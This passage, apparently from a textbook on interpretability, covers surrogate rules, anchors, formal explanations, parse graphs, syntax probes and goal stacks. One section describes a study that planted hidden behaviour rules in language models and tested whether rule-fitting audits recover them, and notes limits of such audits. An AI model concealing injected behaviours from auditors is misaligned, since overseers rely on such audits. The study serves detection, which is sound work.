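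Now take a rule set that matches 880 of the approvals and 60 of the refusals. Its fidelity is 94%, which sounds only slightly better, although it gets 60% of the refusals right instead of none. One remedy is to report fidelity separately for approvals and refusals. Another is to subtract the agreement expected by chance, using a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

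The rule set misses 40 refusals and approves 920 people. Chance agreement is therefore 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.836, and κ = (0.94 − 0.836) ÷ 0.164, or about 0.63, compared with 0 for "approve everyone".

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) looks for simple rules that describe large networks pretrained on tables of data. It requires a κ of at least 0.8, which the rule set with 94% fidelity would not reach. It also requires a rule to keep matching the model after an intervention that preserves only the internal components the rule names, which is a much stricter test than any comparison of outputs.

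### Equal fidelity, different reasons

Even a very high κ does not guarantee that a rule gives the right reason. Suppose that 95 of the 100 refused applicants have both a burden above 63 and less than two years of credit history, and that nobody else in the sample has either. Someone could fit two different rules to these data:

- The debt rule: refuse anyone with a burden above 63, and approve everyone else.
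- The history rule: refuse anyone with less than two years of credit history, and approve everyone else.

The debt rule and the history rule each agree with the network on 995 of the 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 99.5%. One refused applicant has a burden of 70 and 14 months of credit history. She owes too much according to the debt rule, and she might be able to fix that this month. According to the history rule, her credit history is too short, so she can only wait.

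A researcher who can query the network can test the two rules by inventing applicants who have only one of the two problems. More applicants of the same kind would not show which rule is right. Suppose one invented applicant has a burden of 70 and ten years of history, and another has a burden of 20 and 14 months of history. If the network refuses only the first, that supports the debt rule, and if it refuses only the second, that supports the history rule. If it approves both, it probably refuses people only when the two problems occur together, and neither rule is right.

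Equally accurate surrogates can give conflicting explanations of the same system, which *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) calls the Rashomon effect. This also happens in practice. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of turning a random forest into something readable, using 67 real data sets and 11 simulated settings. No method was best at everything. For classification, the rule-extraction method inTrees had the strongest overall results on the real data. But in the simulations, picking the forest's most typical tree came closest to using the same variables as the forest. Mairhöfer and colleagues warn that a surrogate can closely reproduce a forest's predictions while relying on different variables.

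### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, did not try to describe the whole model at once. Their method looks for a rule that covers one decision. An anchor is a set of conditions that the case meets and that almost always lead to the same output, whatever the other inputs are. If *x* is the case and *z* is a random variation of it that still meets the conditions *A*, the requirement is

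P(f(z) = f(x) | z meets A) ≥ τ.

Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. Their anchor for the sentence "This movie is not bad" was the pair of words "not" and "bad". With both words present, the model almost always judged the sentence positive, even when other words changed.

Here is how the search might go for a refused loan applicant, with invented numbers:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to everyone. The model refuses 10% of applicants, so the precision is 0.10.
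2. Try each fact about the applicant as a condition. To test "burden above 63", keep that fact fixed, fill in the rest from other applicants' records, and see how often the model refuses. Suppose this gives 0.70, the best of any single condition.
3. Add another condition. With "external risk estimate below 65", precision rises to 0.97, which is above 0.95.
4. Among the rules that pass, choose the one with the largest coverage. If 40 of 1,000 applicants meet both conditions, the coverage is 4%.

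The real search keeps the ten best candidates in each round, so one bad early choice doesn't ruin it. It also uses most of its queries on candidates with similar precision. Each anchor in the paper took a few seconds to a few minutes to find.

One anchor for a model of loans on the Lending Club website was that a credit score of 649 or less means a bad loan. Across three data sets and three types of model, the anchors' average precision on new cases ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, but their average coverage was only 1.1% to 28.6%. At the lowest coverage, an anchor for one person's predicted rearrest applied to about one other person in 90.

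The base-rate trap applies here too, because the precision of the empty rule is the share of cases that get the output in question. If a model approves 96% of applicants, the empty rule is an anchor for every approval, and the explanation has no content. Ribeiro and colleagues trained their tabular models on balanced versions of the data sets, which makes empty anchors unlikely.

Anchors are also unhelpful for close calls. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000 a year, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, though his record contained only 12 facts. A reader learns little from it except that the case is near the boundary. The Alan Turing Institute adds in a catalogue entry that the method has to divide continuous numbers into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and that it sometimes finds no suitable rule.

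### 252 rules for one unit

Some rule sets are too long to read even though the thing they describe is simple. Consider a single unit in a network that fires when at least 5 of 10 conditions hold. In ordinary if-then form, one rule would be "if conditions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 hold, the unit fires", another would swap condition 5 for condition 6, and so on. The number of ways to choose 5 conditions from 10 is

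10! ÷ (5! × 5!) = 252,

so the full description has 252 rules with five conditions each.

No shorter list of if-then rules will work. If two inputs each have exactly five true conditions, but not the same five, a rule that covered both could only require the conditions they share, which number at most four. That rule would also fire for an input where only the shared conditions are true, but the unit would not. So each of the 252 combinations needs its own rule. A unit that fires when at least 10 of 20 conditions hold needs 184,756 rules.

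A question in TREPAN can express "at least 5 of these 10 conditions are true" in one line. Craven and Shavlik chose this form after finding that earlier methods, which extracted only rules with conditions joined by "and", typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand.

So an explanation's readability depends heavily on the language it is written in. If a network is reported to need 252 rules, that number may reflect the rule format more than the network. If the ten conditions had unequal weights, even "at least 5 of these 10" might not fit, and a points system would be the shorter description.

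But a richer language doesn't guarantee a short explanation. Craven and Shavlik also ran ID2-of-3, which uses the same type of test as TREPAN but learns from the data alone. Its trees for protein-coding DNA contained about 455 conditions on average, compared with 155 for C4.5 and 36 for TREPAN.

### Finding the shortest reason

A user may need only the shortest rule that accounts for the decision at hand, not all 252 rules. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard that rule is to find. They define a sufficient reason, which is like an anchor that allows no exceptions, as a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the remaining inputs are.

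If 7 of the 10 conditions hold in the example above, any 5 of those 7 form a sufficient reason, and no smaller set does. There are 21 such sets of 5, so even choosing the shortest reason may not give a single explanation.

Barceló and colleagues considered models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and sorted questions about them into complexity classes:

| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Single unit | Neural network |
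|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* inputs? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most *k* inputs flip the output? | P | P | NP-complete |

P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, a "yes" is easy to check once someone supplies the solution, but no polynomial-time method works in every case unless P = NP, which is an open question. For a coNP-complete problem, a "no" is easy to check. For example, one counterexample shows that a set of inputs is not a sufficient reason. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and that a "yes" is easy to check only for a computer that could solve any NP problem in a single step.

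By this measure, the shortest reason is easier to find for the unit that needs 252 rules than for a decision tree. For the unit, we can rank the inputs by how strongly they push towards the output and take them from the top until they guarantee it. In a tree, the path to a leaf is always a sufficient reason but may include conditions that don't matter. Suppose a tree first tests whether the applicant has a job, then tests her burden on both branches, with any burden above 63 leading to refusal. The path for a refused applicant with a job is "has a job and burden above 63", though a burden above 63 is enough for refusal.

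These are worst-case results, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge, and a particular network may be much easier to explain. Approximate answers can also be hard to find. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) studied reasons that only have to hold with a chosen probability. For a single decision by a neural network, they proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a reason within any fixed factor of the shortest.

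They also found that some whole-model versions are easy. With a fixed data set, a polynomial-time program can find a set of inputs, none of which can be dropped, that settles the output with the chosen probability, averaged over all cases. This guarantee is useful, but the result lists inputs without values or thresholds, so it is closer to a list of cues than to a decision rule.

Comparing whole models is hard too. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any forest can be turned into a single tree that gives the same output for every input. But deciding whether a given tree and forest are equivalent is NP-hard.

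Programs called verifiers can sometimes prove that a reason is sufficient, usually for small changes to the other inputs. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) report in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that the best explanations of this type are hard to compute beyond small networks or inputs with few dimensions. When a verifier runs out of time on a pixel, the standard method keeps that pixel in the explanation, even though nobody has shown that it matters. For one handwritten digit, the resulting explanation covered much of the image. De Palma and colleagues instead put such pixels in a separate "unknown" group. The remaining group is smaller and contains only pixels that the verifier has shown can change the answer.

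*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller explanations and shorter running times on medium-sized and large networks. But *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) notes that the verification these methods depend on does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

### RuleSHAP and other recent methods

Surrogate trees are still used, often to approximate a network's behaviour around one case. A program makes many slightly altered copies of the case, labels them with the network and fits a small model to the results. LIME, the best-known method of this type, usually fits a weighted sum. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the sum with a tree trained as a small neural network. On a diabetes data set, the tree scored 0.92 for fidelity, measured as R² (the share of the variation in the original model's output that the surrogate reproduces),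 against 0.89 for the weighted sum and 0.56 for an ordinary decision tree. The simpler surrogates, however, gave more consistent explanations when the program ran again with new random copies.

In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) applied rule fitting to language models with a method called RuleSHAP. This kind of rule fitting needs numerical data, so Sovrano first had to convert the text to numbers. Each language model rated thousands of topics from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common or controversial they are and how positively people discuss them. The model then wrote an explanation of each topic, and Sovrano scored the explanations on measures including length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity.

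To know what the right answer was, Sovrano planted rules. One of them told the model to write several paragraphs whenever a topic scored at most 2 for being common and at least 3 for being positive. RuleSHAP then worked as follows:

1. Estimate how much each of the 11 properties affects the output, using SHAP, a method that divides credit for an output among the inputs.
2. Grow many decision trees that favour the properties with the most credit, and turn their paths into candidate rules.
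3. Fit a weighted sum of these rules to the output, with a penalty that removes most of them and is harsher on rules about unimportant properties.
4. Rank the remaining rules by weight.

For GPT-4o, the top rule for length was the planted one, with a weight of about 2,006 compared with 111 for the next rule. Across five models released in 2023 and 2024, RuleSHAP ranked the exact planted rule first 57% of the time. RuleFit, the older method it builds on, did so 31% of the time, and ordinary decision trees never did. But RuleSHAP produced between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, so readers have to rely on the ranking.

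RuleSHAP's advantage over RuleFit almost disappears if the test is whether the top rule selects the right topics, regardless of its wording. On a correlation measure where 1 is perfect, RuleSHAP scored 0.76 and RuleFit 0.75. RuleFit's top rules, like the debt and history rules, often contained the wrong conditions but selected much the same topics.

The test was also easier than a real audit. A program outside the language model checked the 11 ratings and added the extra instruction when they met the planted conditions. RuleSHAP used the same ratings, so it could always express the correct rule. In a real audit, a model's behavior may depend on something the 11 ratings don't capture.

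The choice of rule language mattered even here. One planted condition was that a topic's rating for being interdisciplinary was 1, 3 or 5. This could be written as "the rating is odd", but RuleSHAP can only use thresholds, so it would need three separate ranges. RuleSHAP ranked the right rule first for 40% of the planted rules in that group, compared with 72% of those that joined two simple conditions with "and". Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich later used RuleSHAP only to propose rules, which they then tied to activations inside the model (*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, 2026).

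### Where fitted rules can be trusted

Fitted rules work best on small tables whose columns mean something to the reader. "Burden above 63" is a condition an applicant can understand, and a researcher who doubts it can test it with an invented applicant. Fitted rules are also useful in a small region around one case, where even a complicated model may behave simply.

The inputs can also be short texts. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a system that answers questions about pictures. For one photo of a dog, the anchor for its answer was the single word "What", and the system also answered "dog" when asked "What floor is featured in this picture?"

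Rules are much harder to write for raw images, because a condition on the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a reader. Ribeiro and colleagues used patches of the image, and tested an anchor by keeping its patches and filling in the rest from another picture. The network still identified a beagle with high confidence when the dog was underwater or had a human body. This reveals something about the network, but Ribeiro and colleagues concede that such images are unrealistic and that the explanations can't be compared across pictures.

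Long texts have too many possible word combinations to query the network on all of them, so someone has to choose in advance which properties to score, as Sovrano did. The rules can then use only those properties.

A fidelity score also holds only for inputs like those used to measure it. A tree that agrees with a network on 99% of past applicants may badly mispredict the network's decision on the first applicant from abroad with no credit file. Generating extra inputs helps, but TREPAN draws the value for each column separately, so it can produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The tree can then use some of its 15 questions to match the network's answers about applicants who could not exist.

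You can at least tell when an anchor doesn't apply by checking whether a new applicant meets its conditions. But a tree sends every applicant to some leaf, so the reason it gives for the applicant from abroad will look as well supported as any other.

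## Parse graphs and how a decision was put together

A decision rule works well for explaining a loan decision, where a few conditions settle one answer. It works less well for a robot that has to carry out a dozen actions in the right order, or a language model that has to match each verb with the right noun. In those cases the reader needs to know how the parts fit together, and a parse graph shows this.

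### What a grammar allows

A grammar is a set of rules for building larger units out of smaller ones. Linguists write grammars for sentences, but the same notation works for sequences of actions. One common notation, the And-Or graph, has three types of node. An And-node stands for a unit that needs all of its parts. An Or-node stands for a choice between alternatives, each with a probability. A terminal node is a single step, such as twisting a cap, that the grammar doesn't divide further.

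Here is a small invented grammar for opening a bottle:

- Open the bottle (And-node): grasp the cap, release the lock, twist, take off the cap.
- Release the lock (Or-node): push down (0.5), pinch the sides (0.2) or do nothing (0.3).
- Take off the cap (Or-node): pull (0.7), or regrip, twist again and pull (0.3).

Choosing one branch at every Or-node produces a parse graph. This grammar allows 3 × 2 = 6 of them, and each one's probability is the product of its branch probabilities. Pushing down and then pulling has a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, the highest of the six. Pinching and then regripping has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

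If we see the robot pinch the cap, only two of the six graphs remain possible, with probabilities of 0.14 and 0.06. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.7 for the graph that ends with a simple pull and 0.3 for the one with a second twist.

A parse graph can also determine what a sequence means. "The clerk answered the applicant with a letter" has two parse graphs. If "with a letter" attaches to "answered", the clerk replied by post, and if it attaches to "applicant", the applicant was holding a letter. A list of the words a system looked at would be the same for both meanings.

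In the terms used earlier, a parse graph is a local explanation and the grammar is a global one. The parse graph shows only the branches the system took, so a reader also needs the grammar to see what else the system could have done.

### A robot that opens medicine bottles

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, built a robot that learned to open medicine bottles and could display its parse graph as it worked. The task is hard to learn from video because a camera can't measure how hard a hand presses on a safety cap, so people demonstrated it wearing a glove with 26 force sensors. They gave 64 demonstrations: 29 on a bottle with no lock, 23 on one with a push-and-twist cap and 12 on one with a pinch-and-twist cap.

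A program then induced a grammar, meaning that it worked out the nodes and probabilities from the labelled sequences of actions. It built the grammar up piece by piece, looking for a grammar *G* that scores well on

p(G | X) ∝ e^(−α‖G‖) × p(x₁ | G) × p(x₂ | G) × … × p(x₆₄ | G),

where *X* is the set of demonstrations x₁ to x₆₄, ‖G‖ is the size of the grammar and α is a constant. The terms on the right favour a grammar that makes the demonstrations likely. The first term penalises size, because otherwise a grammar could do very well by simply listing all 64 sequences.

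The branch probabilities therefore describe what the demonstrators did, including which bottles they happened to open. Twelve of the demonstrations used the bottle that needs pinching, and pinching would probably have a higher probability in the grammar if more of them had. The grammar can combine the basic actions, which Edmonds and colleagues designed by hand, into sequences that nobody demonstrated, but it can't add new actions.

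The second part of the system is a neural network that predicts the next action from touch. A robot gripper has fewer fingers and sensors than a human hand, so the network has to translate between them:

1. It compresses 80 measurements of a demonstrator's hand, covering forces and pose, into 8 numbers.
2. It converts four measurements from the robot's gripper into 8 numbers of the same kind, as if the robot were a person in an equivalent position.
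3. From those 8 numbers and the current action, it gives each possible next action a probability.

A parser combines the grammar with the touch network. It is a version of the Earley parser, a standard algorithm for finding the structures a grammar allows for a given sequence. At each step, it searches for the grammatical sequence with the highest joint probability under the grammar and the touch network, and the robot carries out the next action in that sequence. Once the robot acts, the parser treats that action as certain and drops every sequence that contradicts it.

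### How touch can overrule the grammar

A simplified step shows how this works, again with invented numbers. After the actions so far, the grammar gives "push" a probability of 0.6 and "twist" 0.4. The touch network gives "push" 0.2 and "twist" 0.8. Multiplying the two gives

push: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
twist: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.44, gives about 0.27 for "push" and 0.73 for "twist". The robot twists, although it would probably have pushed if it had used only the grammar.

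The real parser compares longer sequences, but the same reversal can happen. In a worked example from Edmonds and colleagues, the grammar gives "grasp, push" a probability of 0.6 and "grasp, pinch" 0.4. With the sensor evidence included, "grasp, push" scores 0.060 and "grasp, pinch" scores 0.119. Touch can't make the robot take an action that the grammar rules out, because the grammar probability is zero and multiplying it by the touch evidence still gives zero.

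In the simplified step, the parse graph on the screen would correctly show "twist" as the parser's choice for the next action, but it would leave out the touch evidence that decided that choice. A viewer could easily conclude that the robot twisted because twisting usually comes next, even though pushing was more common at that point.

Edmonds and colleagues also designed a touch panel, which colours the palm of the gripper from green for no force to red for strong force. Someone who sees both panels has more information, but still can't tell which of the two sources determined the choice, because the touch panel shows the forces as colours and leaves out the 0.2 and 0.8 that the network derived from them.

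This gap matters most for the difficult bottles, where a viewer has most reason to want an explanation. The robot tried to open five bottles 31 times each, and two of the bottles were not in the demonstrations. The combined system succeeded more often than the grammar alone (χ²(1) = 10.09, P = 0.0015) or touch alone (χ²(1) = 13.01, P < 0.001), while the grammar and touch did about equally well (χ²(1) = 0.13, P = 0.72). The grammar alone was slightly better than touch alone on the bottle with no lock, but touch was better on the pinch-and-twist bottle because the robot has to feel whether it is pinching in the right place. The parse graph therefore leaves out the most for the pinch-and-twist bottle, which was also the hardest of the three training bottles to open.

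### What 150 people made of the displays

Edmonds and colleagues recruited 163 students to find out which display helps people most, and excluded 13 who had not understood the touch panel. The remaining 150 were in five groups. Everyone watched the same two videos, one in which the robot opened a bottle and one in which it failed. One group saw only the videos. Three groups also saw a live panel showing the parse graph, the touch display or both. The fifth group read a short summary after each video of why the robot had succeeded or failed.

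Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted or believed that the robot could open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new successful attempt without any explanation. The video stopped after each action, and they chose the robot's next action from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| What the group saw | Mean trust (0–100) | Next action predicted correctly |
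|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Parse graph | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Touch display | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Parse graph and touch display | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

The groups differed on both trust (F(4,145) = 2.85, P = 0.026) and prediction (F(4,145) = 3.12, P = 0.017). Compared with videos only, the results were:

- The parse graph raised trust (t(58) = 2.27, P = 0.027) and prediction (t(58) = 2.99, P = 0.004).
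- Both panels together also raised trust (t(58) = 2.42, P = 0.019) and prediction (t(58) = 3.29, P = 0.002).
- The touch display alone had no significant effect on either.
- The text summary improved prediction (t(58) = 2.14, P = 0.036) but not trust.

The evidence on prediction is stronger than the evidence on trust. Five groups make ten possible pairs, so a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require a P value below 0.005. The two prediction results for the parse graph meet that standard, but none of the trust results do.

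Edmonds and colleagues conclude that summary text is not an effective way to gain trust. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text, because the summaries also came later and had less detail than the panels. Edmonds and colleagues wrote the summaries by hand from the robot's action plan, which can introduce errors. The sample summary in their overview of the project mentions three pushes and three twists, but the action sequence printed with it has three pushes and only two twists.

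Higher trust may also be unwarranted. The robot in the videos was equally good at opening bottles whichever panel appeared beside it, yet people who saw the parse graph rated it about ten points higher. They may have had a good reason, since the graph showed them that the robot had a sensible plan, but they may also have been impressed by the display. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that the display "likely evokes a sense that the robot actively makes rational decisions". The study didn't compare people's ratings with how often the robot succeeds. A better test would add a robot that fails most of the time and measure whether the parse graph makes people trust it less.

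It makes more sense to treat correct predictions as a measure of understanding than as a second measure of trust, as Edmonds and colleagues do, because someone can predict exactly how a bad robot will fail without trusting it. If predictions measure understanding, the experiment is good evidence that a parse graph helps people learn the order of a robot's actions, and that they still remember it when the graph is gone.

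### Finding a tree in a language model

The robot's parse graph is faithful for the part of the decision it covers, because the parser uses the grammar to choose each action. A language model usually has no parser. It learns from a large amount of text to predict words, and represents each word as a list of hundreds or thousands of activations. If it works out the structure of a sentence, it does so somewhere in those activations.

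*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) describes a method that uses dependency trees, a type of parse graph that links words directly to each other. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt's blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food." The words "store was out of food" appear together, but the chef is the one who has run out. In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was", and "store" is four links away.

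A structural probe tries to recover these distances from the activations. If *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the activations for two words, the probe multiplies their difference by a matrix *B* and takes the squared length of the result:

d(i, j)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ)).

Training adjusts *B* to bring this number as close as possible to the distance in the tree, for every pair of words in thousands of sentences that people have parsed. *B* is the same for all sentences, and the language model doesn't change.

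Suppose *B* reduces each word to a point on a plane, with "chef" at (0, 0), "was" at (0, 1) and "store" at (√3, 0). The squared distance is 1 from "chef" to "was", 3 from "chef" to "store", and 3 + 1 = 4 from "store" to "was". These match the distances in the tree exactly. Squaring is useful because when two parts of a path are at right angles, their squared lengths add up, as the links in a tree do.

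To turn the distances into a tree, the program links all the words without making any loops, keeping the total distance as short as possible. Hewitt and Manning counted how many of these links were correct, ignoring their direction. In the best layer (one stage of the network's processing) of BERT-large, a language model from 2018, 82.5% were correct, compared with 48.9% when each word is linked to the next. BERT-large was not trained on syntax trees, and the probe needed only about 64 to 128 of the 1,024 dimensions that the model uses for each word.

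Even when a network's own weights were random, the probe placed 59.8% of links correctly. The network's inputs were word representations that contained no information about context. So some of a probe's success comes from the words and their order rather than from anything the network has learned about syntax.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found more specific weaknesses in structural probes, which tend to link words that stand close together. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a gap of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The probes also did badly on deeply nested sentences, though overall they were far more accurate than the raw activations or a tree that just links neighbouring words. The predictability of a word made little difference to their accuracy,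 which suggests that the probes pick up more than common word combinations.

A reader given one of these trees as an explanation can't tell which links come from the model and which come from the probe's tendency to link neighbouring words. The errors are also likely to occur in long sentences, where a tree would be most useful.

### Better trees don't predict better grammar

If models use the trees that probes find, we might expect models whose trees are easier to recover to be better at grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on each model and measured how well each probe recovered the trees of grammatical sentences.

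They measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. One pair contrasts "Many girls insulted themselves" with the same sentence ending in "herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

Probe accuracy was a very poor predictor of BLiMP scores. For the structural probe, differences in accuracy explained about 5% of the variation in scores between models, and the relation was not statistically significant (P = 0.117). For a probe that predicts which word each word depends on, the estimated effect was zero (P = 0.998).

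Agarwal and colleagues also looked at 13 areas of grammar separately. Only one, agreement between words like "themselves" and the nouns they refer to, showed a significant relation. They are rightly cautious about this result. They also trained a control probe to recover similarities in word meaning rather than syntax, and its accuracy significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms. With this many comparisons, a single match between a probe and a task is weak evidence.

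This comparison between models could hide a real relation, because all 32 models might use a syntax tree but store it in different ways, some of which are easier for a probe to read.

The comparisons within models are harder to explain away. For some difficult sets of sentence pairs, Agarwal and colleagues identified the link that ought to decide the answer, such as that between a subject and its verb. They checked whether the model tended to get a pair right when the probe found that link and wrong when it didn't. On three of the four sets, the two outcomes agreed only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, when a coin toss would match the model's results about half the time.

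So a correct tree from a probe is poor evidence that the model will handle the sentence correctly. But Agarwal and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so their results can't rule out that models use some syntactic structure that these probes measure badly.

### Changing the activations

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, used interventions to look for such structure. Some of their sentences contain a gap. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. In "The man knows that the teacher liked", the object is still missing, and the next word could be "her". To continue either sentence correctly, the model has to use information from "who" or "that", several words back.

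Their method, activation patching, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the "who" sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on the "that" sentence, but replace the activations of one component with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the model's prediction moves from "her" towards a full stop.

If the prediction changes a lot, that component carries information that affects the output. In Pythia 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the effect at the last word came mainly from a few attention heads, which pass information from earlier words to later ones. Three stood out, and these mattered in all seven constructions that Kumon and Yanaka tested, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the man that the boss scared". A control task, completing "Paris is the capital of", gave a different pattern. The other models they tested, with up to 12 billion parameters,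 also used a shared mechanism for the seven constructions, though in earlier layers.

Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the output of the three heads in Pythia 1B by up to 1.5 and ran BLiMP again. Accuracy on sentences with gaps rose or stayed the same. It also rose for subject–verb agreement, but only when a phrase or clause containing another noun came between the subject and the verb. The heads may therefore handle links between distant words in general.

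Words like "any" and "ever" usually need a suitable context, such as a negation or a question. Kumon and Yanaka compared eight such contexts and found no shared mechanism. Different components of the model mattered in different contexts. Linguists have tried to account for these contexts with a single principle, but explaining the model's output by that principle would probably be wrong.

These results are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues, because a model can depend heavily on a few syntactic links without its performance tracking how well a probe recovers the whole tree. The three heads carry information from "who" to the verb, which corresponds roughly to one link. Kumon and Yanaka didn't show that the model builds the rest of the tree, so their work supports a statement like "the model ended the sentence because 'who' was the object of 'liked'", but not displaying a full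 parse graph as the reason.

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, combined a probe with an intervention. They compared questions such as:

- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

The dependency trees used to train the probe place the pronoun and the verb "eat" one link apart in all three questions. But in all 13 models that Chen and Chin tested, the probe put the two words closest together in the "think" question, further apart in the "see" question, and furthest apart in the "expect" question. The activations evidently contain distinctions that the trees leave out. Chen and Chin argue that a theory in which sentences are built in stages, called phases, would predict this pattern, but they present it as only one possible account.

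Chen and Chin then replaced the activations for "expect" with those for "think", leaving the words of the question unchanged, and did the same in reverse. They predicted that the first swap would move the pronoun closer to "eat" and further from "what", and that the reverse swap would do the opposite. All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models. This shows that information at one verb affects how those models represent later words. However, they measured changes in probe distances, not in what the models wrote, and they leave open whether the models' behaviour relies on this structure.

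### Why a readable tree may not be a used one

Suppose a tiny network has two activations, *a* and *b*, and its output is 2*b*. The activation *a* is 1 when "with a letter" attaches to "applicant" and 0 when it attaches to "answered". A probe can read the attachment perfectly from *a*, which makes the attachment decodable. But changing *a* from 1 to 0 has no effect on the output, because the network doesn't use *a* to compute it.

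A large network may contain such information because it was useful for predicting some other word, or because it follows from things the network represents anyway, such as word order and parts of speech. The probe adds to the problem because it is trained on correct trees and can assemble one from whatever clues it finds. Hewitt acknowledges in the post that a probe only answers the question "does my model encode X phenomenon in a manner extractable by my probe?"

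As with the debt rule and the history rule, more data of the same kind won't help if *a* and *b* rise and fall together in every ordinary sentence. Only changing *a* while holding *b* fixed can show that *a* doesn't matter.

Interventions can also mislead, because replacing the activations for a word may change its meaning, position and grammatical role all at once, so an effect on the output doesn't show which change caused it. Kumon and Yanaka therefore varied the words and included the control task about capitals. They also tried a method that learns which direction in the activations to change, and it gave much weaker results on new vocabulary and sentence patterns. Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar problem in a 2021 study by Tucker, Qian and Levy, where erasing the information that a probe had found could change a model's behaviour predictably, but not reliably across models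 or probes.

Most research on syntax in language models hasn't attempted this kind of test. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles and found that only 19% used interventions. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, though this figure may be inflated because positive results are easier to publish.

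A researcher could test a link in a parse graph in the same way as the threat feature in the tic-tac-toe network. Suppose a model, given the sentence about the clerk, answers that the applicant was holding the letter, and a probe attaches "with a letter" to "applicant". If an intervention attaches the phrase to "answered" instead and the model gives the same answer, the original link did not produce that answer.

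## Goal stacks and what the system was trying to do

A goal stack shows what a task is for by listing what the system is trying to achieve now and the larger goals that this serves. A parse graph shows only how the steps of the task fit together, so the graph for opening a medicine bottle would be the same whether the robot was fetching someone's pills or throwing old ones away.

### A robot makes pancakes

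Pancakes are a recurring example in research on goals. *Robotic Roommates Making Pancakes*, by Beetz, Klank and colleagues, describes a public experiment in which two robots made pancakes from instructions they had retrieved from the web. One robot took the pancake mix out of the refrigerator, and the other cooked and flipped the pancakes.

A simpler, invented robot pushes a subgoal onto the stack when it can't reach a goal in a single action. Once it has achieved that subgoal, it removes ("pops") the subgoal and returns to the goal underneath.

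| Step | What happens | Stack afterwards, current goal first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone orders pancakes | make pancakes |
| 2 | There is no batter | make batter; make pancakes |
| 3 | The bowl is empty | collect ingredients; make batter; make pancakes |
| 4 | The robot fills the bowl from the cupboard | make batter; make pancakes |
| 5 | The ingredients need mixing | mix ingredients; make batter; make pancakes |
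| 6 | The batter is smooth | make pancakes |
| 7 | The pan is hot | cook a pancake; make pancakes |
| 8 | The first side is ready | flip the pancake; cook a pancake; make pancakes |

If someone asks at step 5 why the robot is stirring, the robot can use the stack to answer that it is stirring to mix the ingredients, mixing them to make batter, and making batter to make pancakes. A doctor who typed WHY several times in MYCIN moved up its goal tree in the same way.

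The robot needs more than the stack to answer other questions at step 5. "Why did you open the cupboard?" asks about a goal that the robot has already removed from the stack, so the robot can answer only if it keeps a log. The answer to "Why are you mixing by hand?" depends on the robot's belief that there is no mixer, but the stack contains only goals.

### When several goals compete

A strict stack has exactly one goal in charge, and the goals underneath wait unchanged until their turn comes. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argued that human memory doesn't work like this. In their model, every goal has an activation, which measures how readily a person will recall it, and the most active goal directs behaviour. (This activation belongs to a whole goal, not to a single unit in a neural network.) Leaving cues aside, the activation is

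m = ln(n ÷ √T),

where *n* is how many times the person has recalled the goal and *T* is its age, here in seconds.

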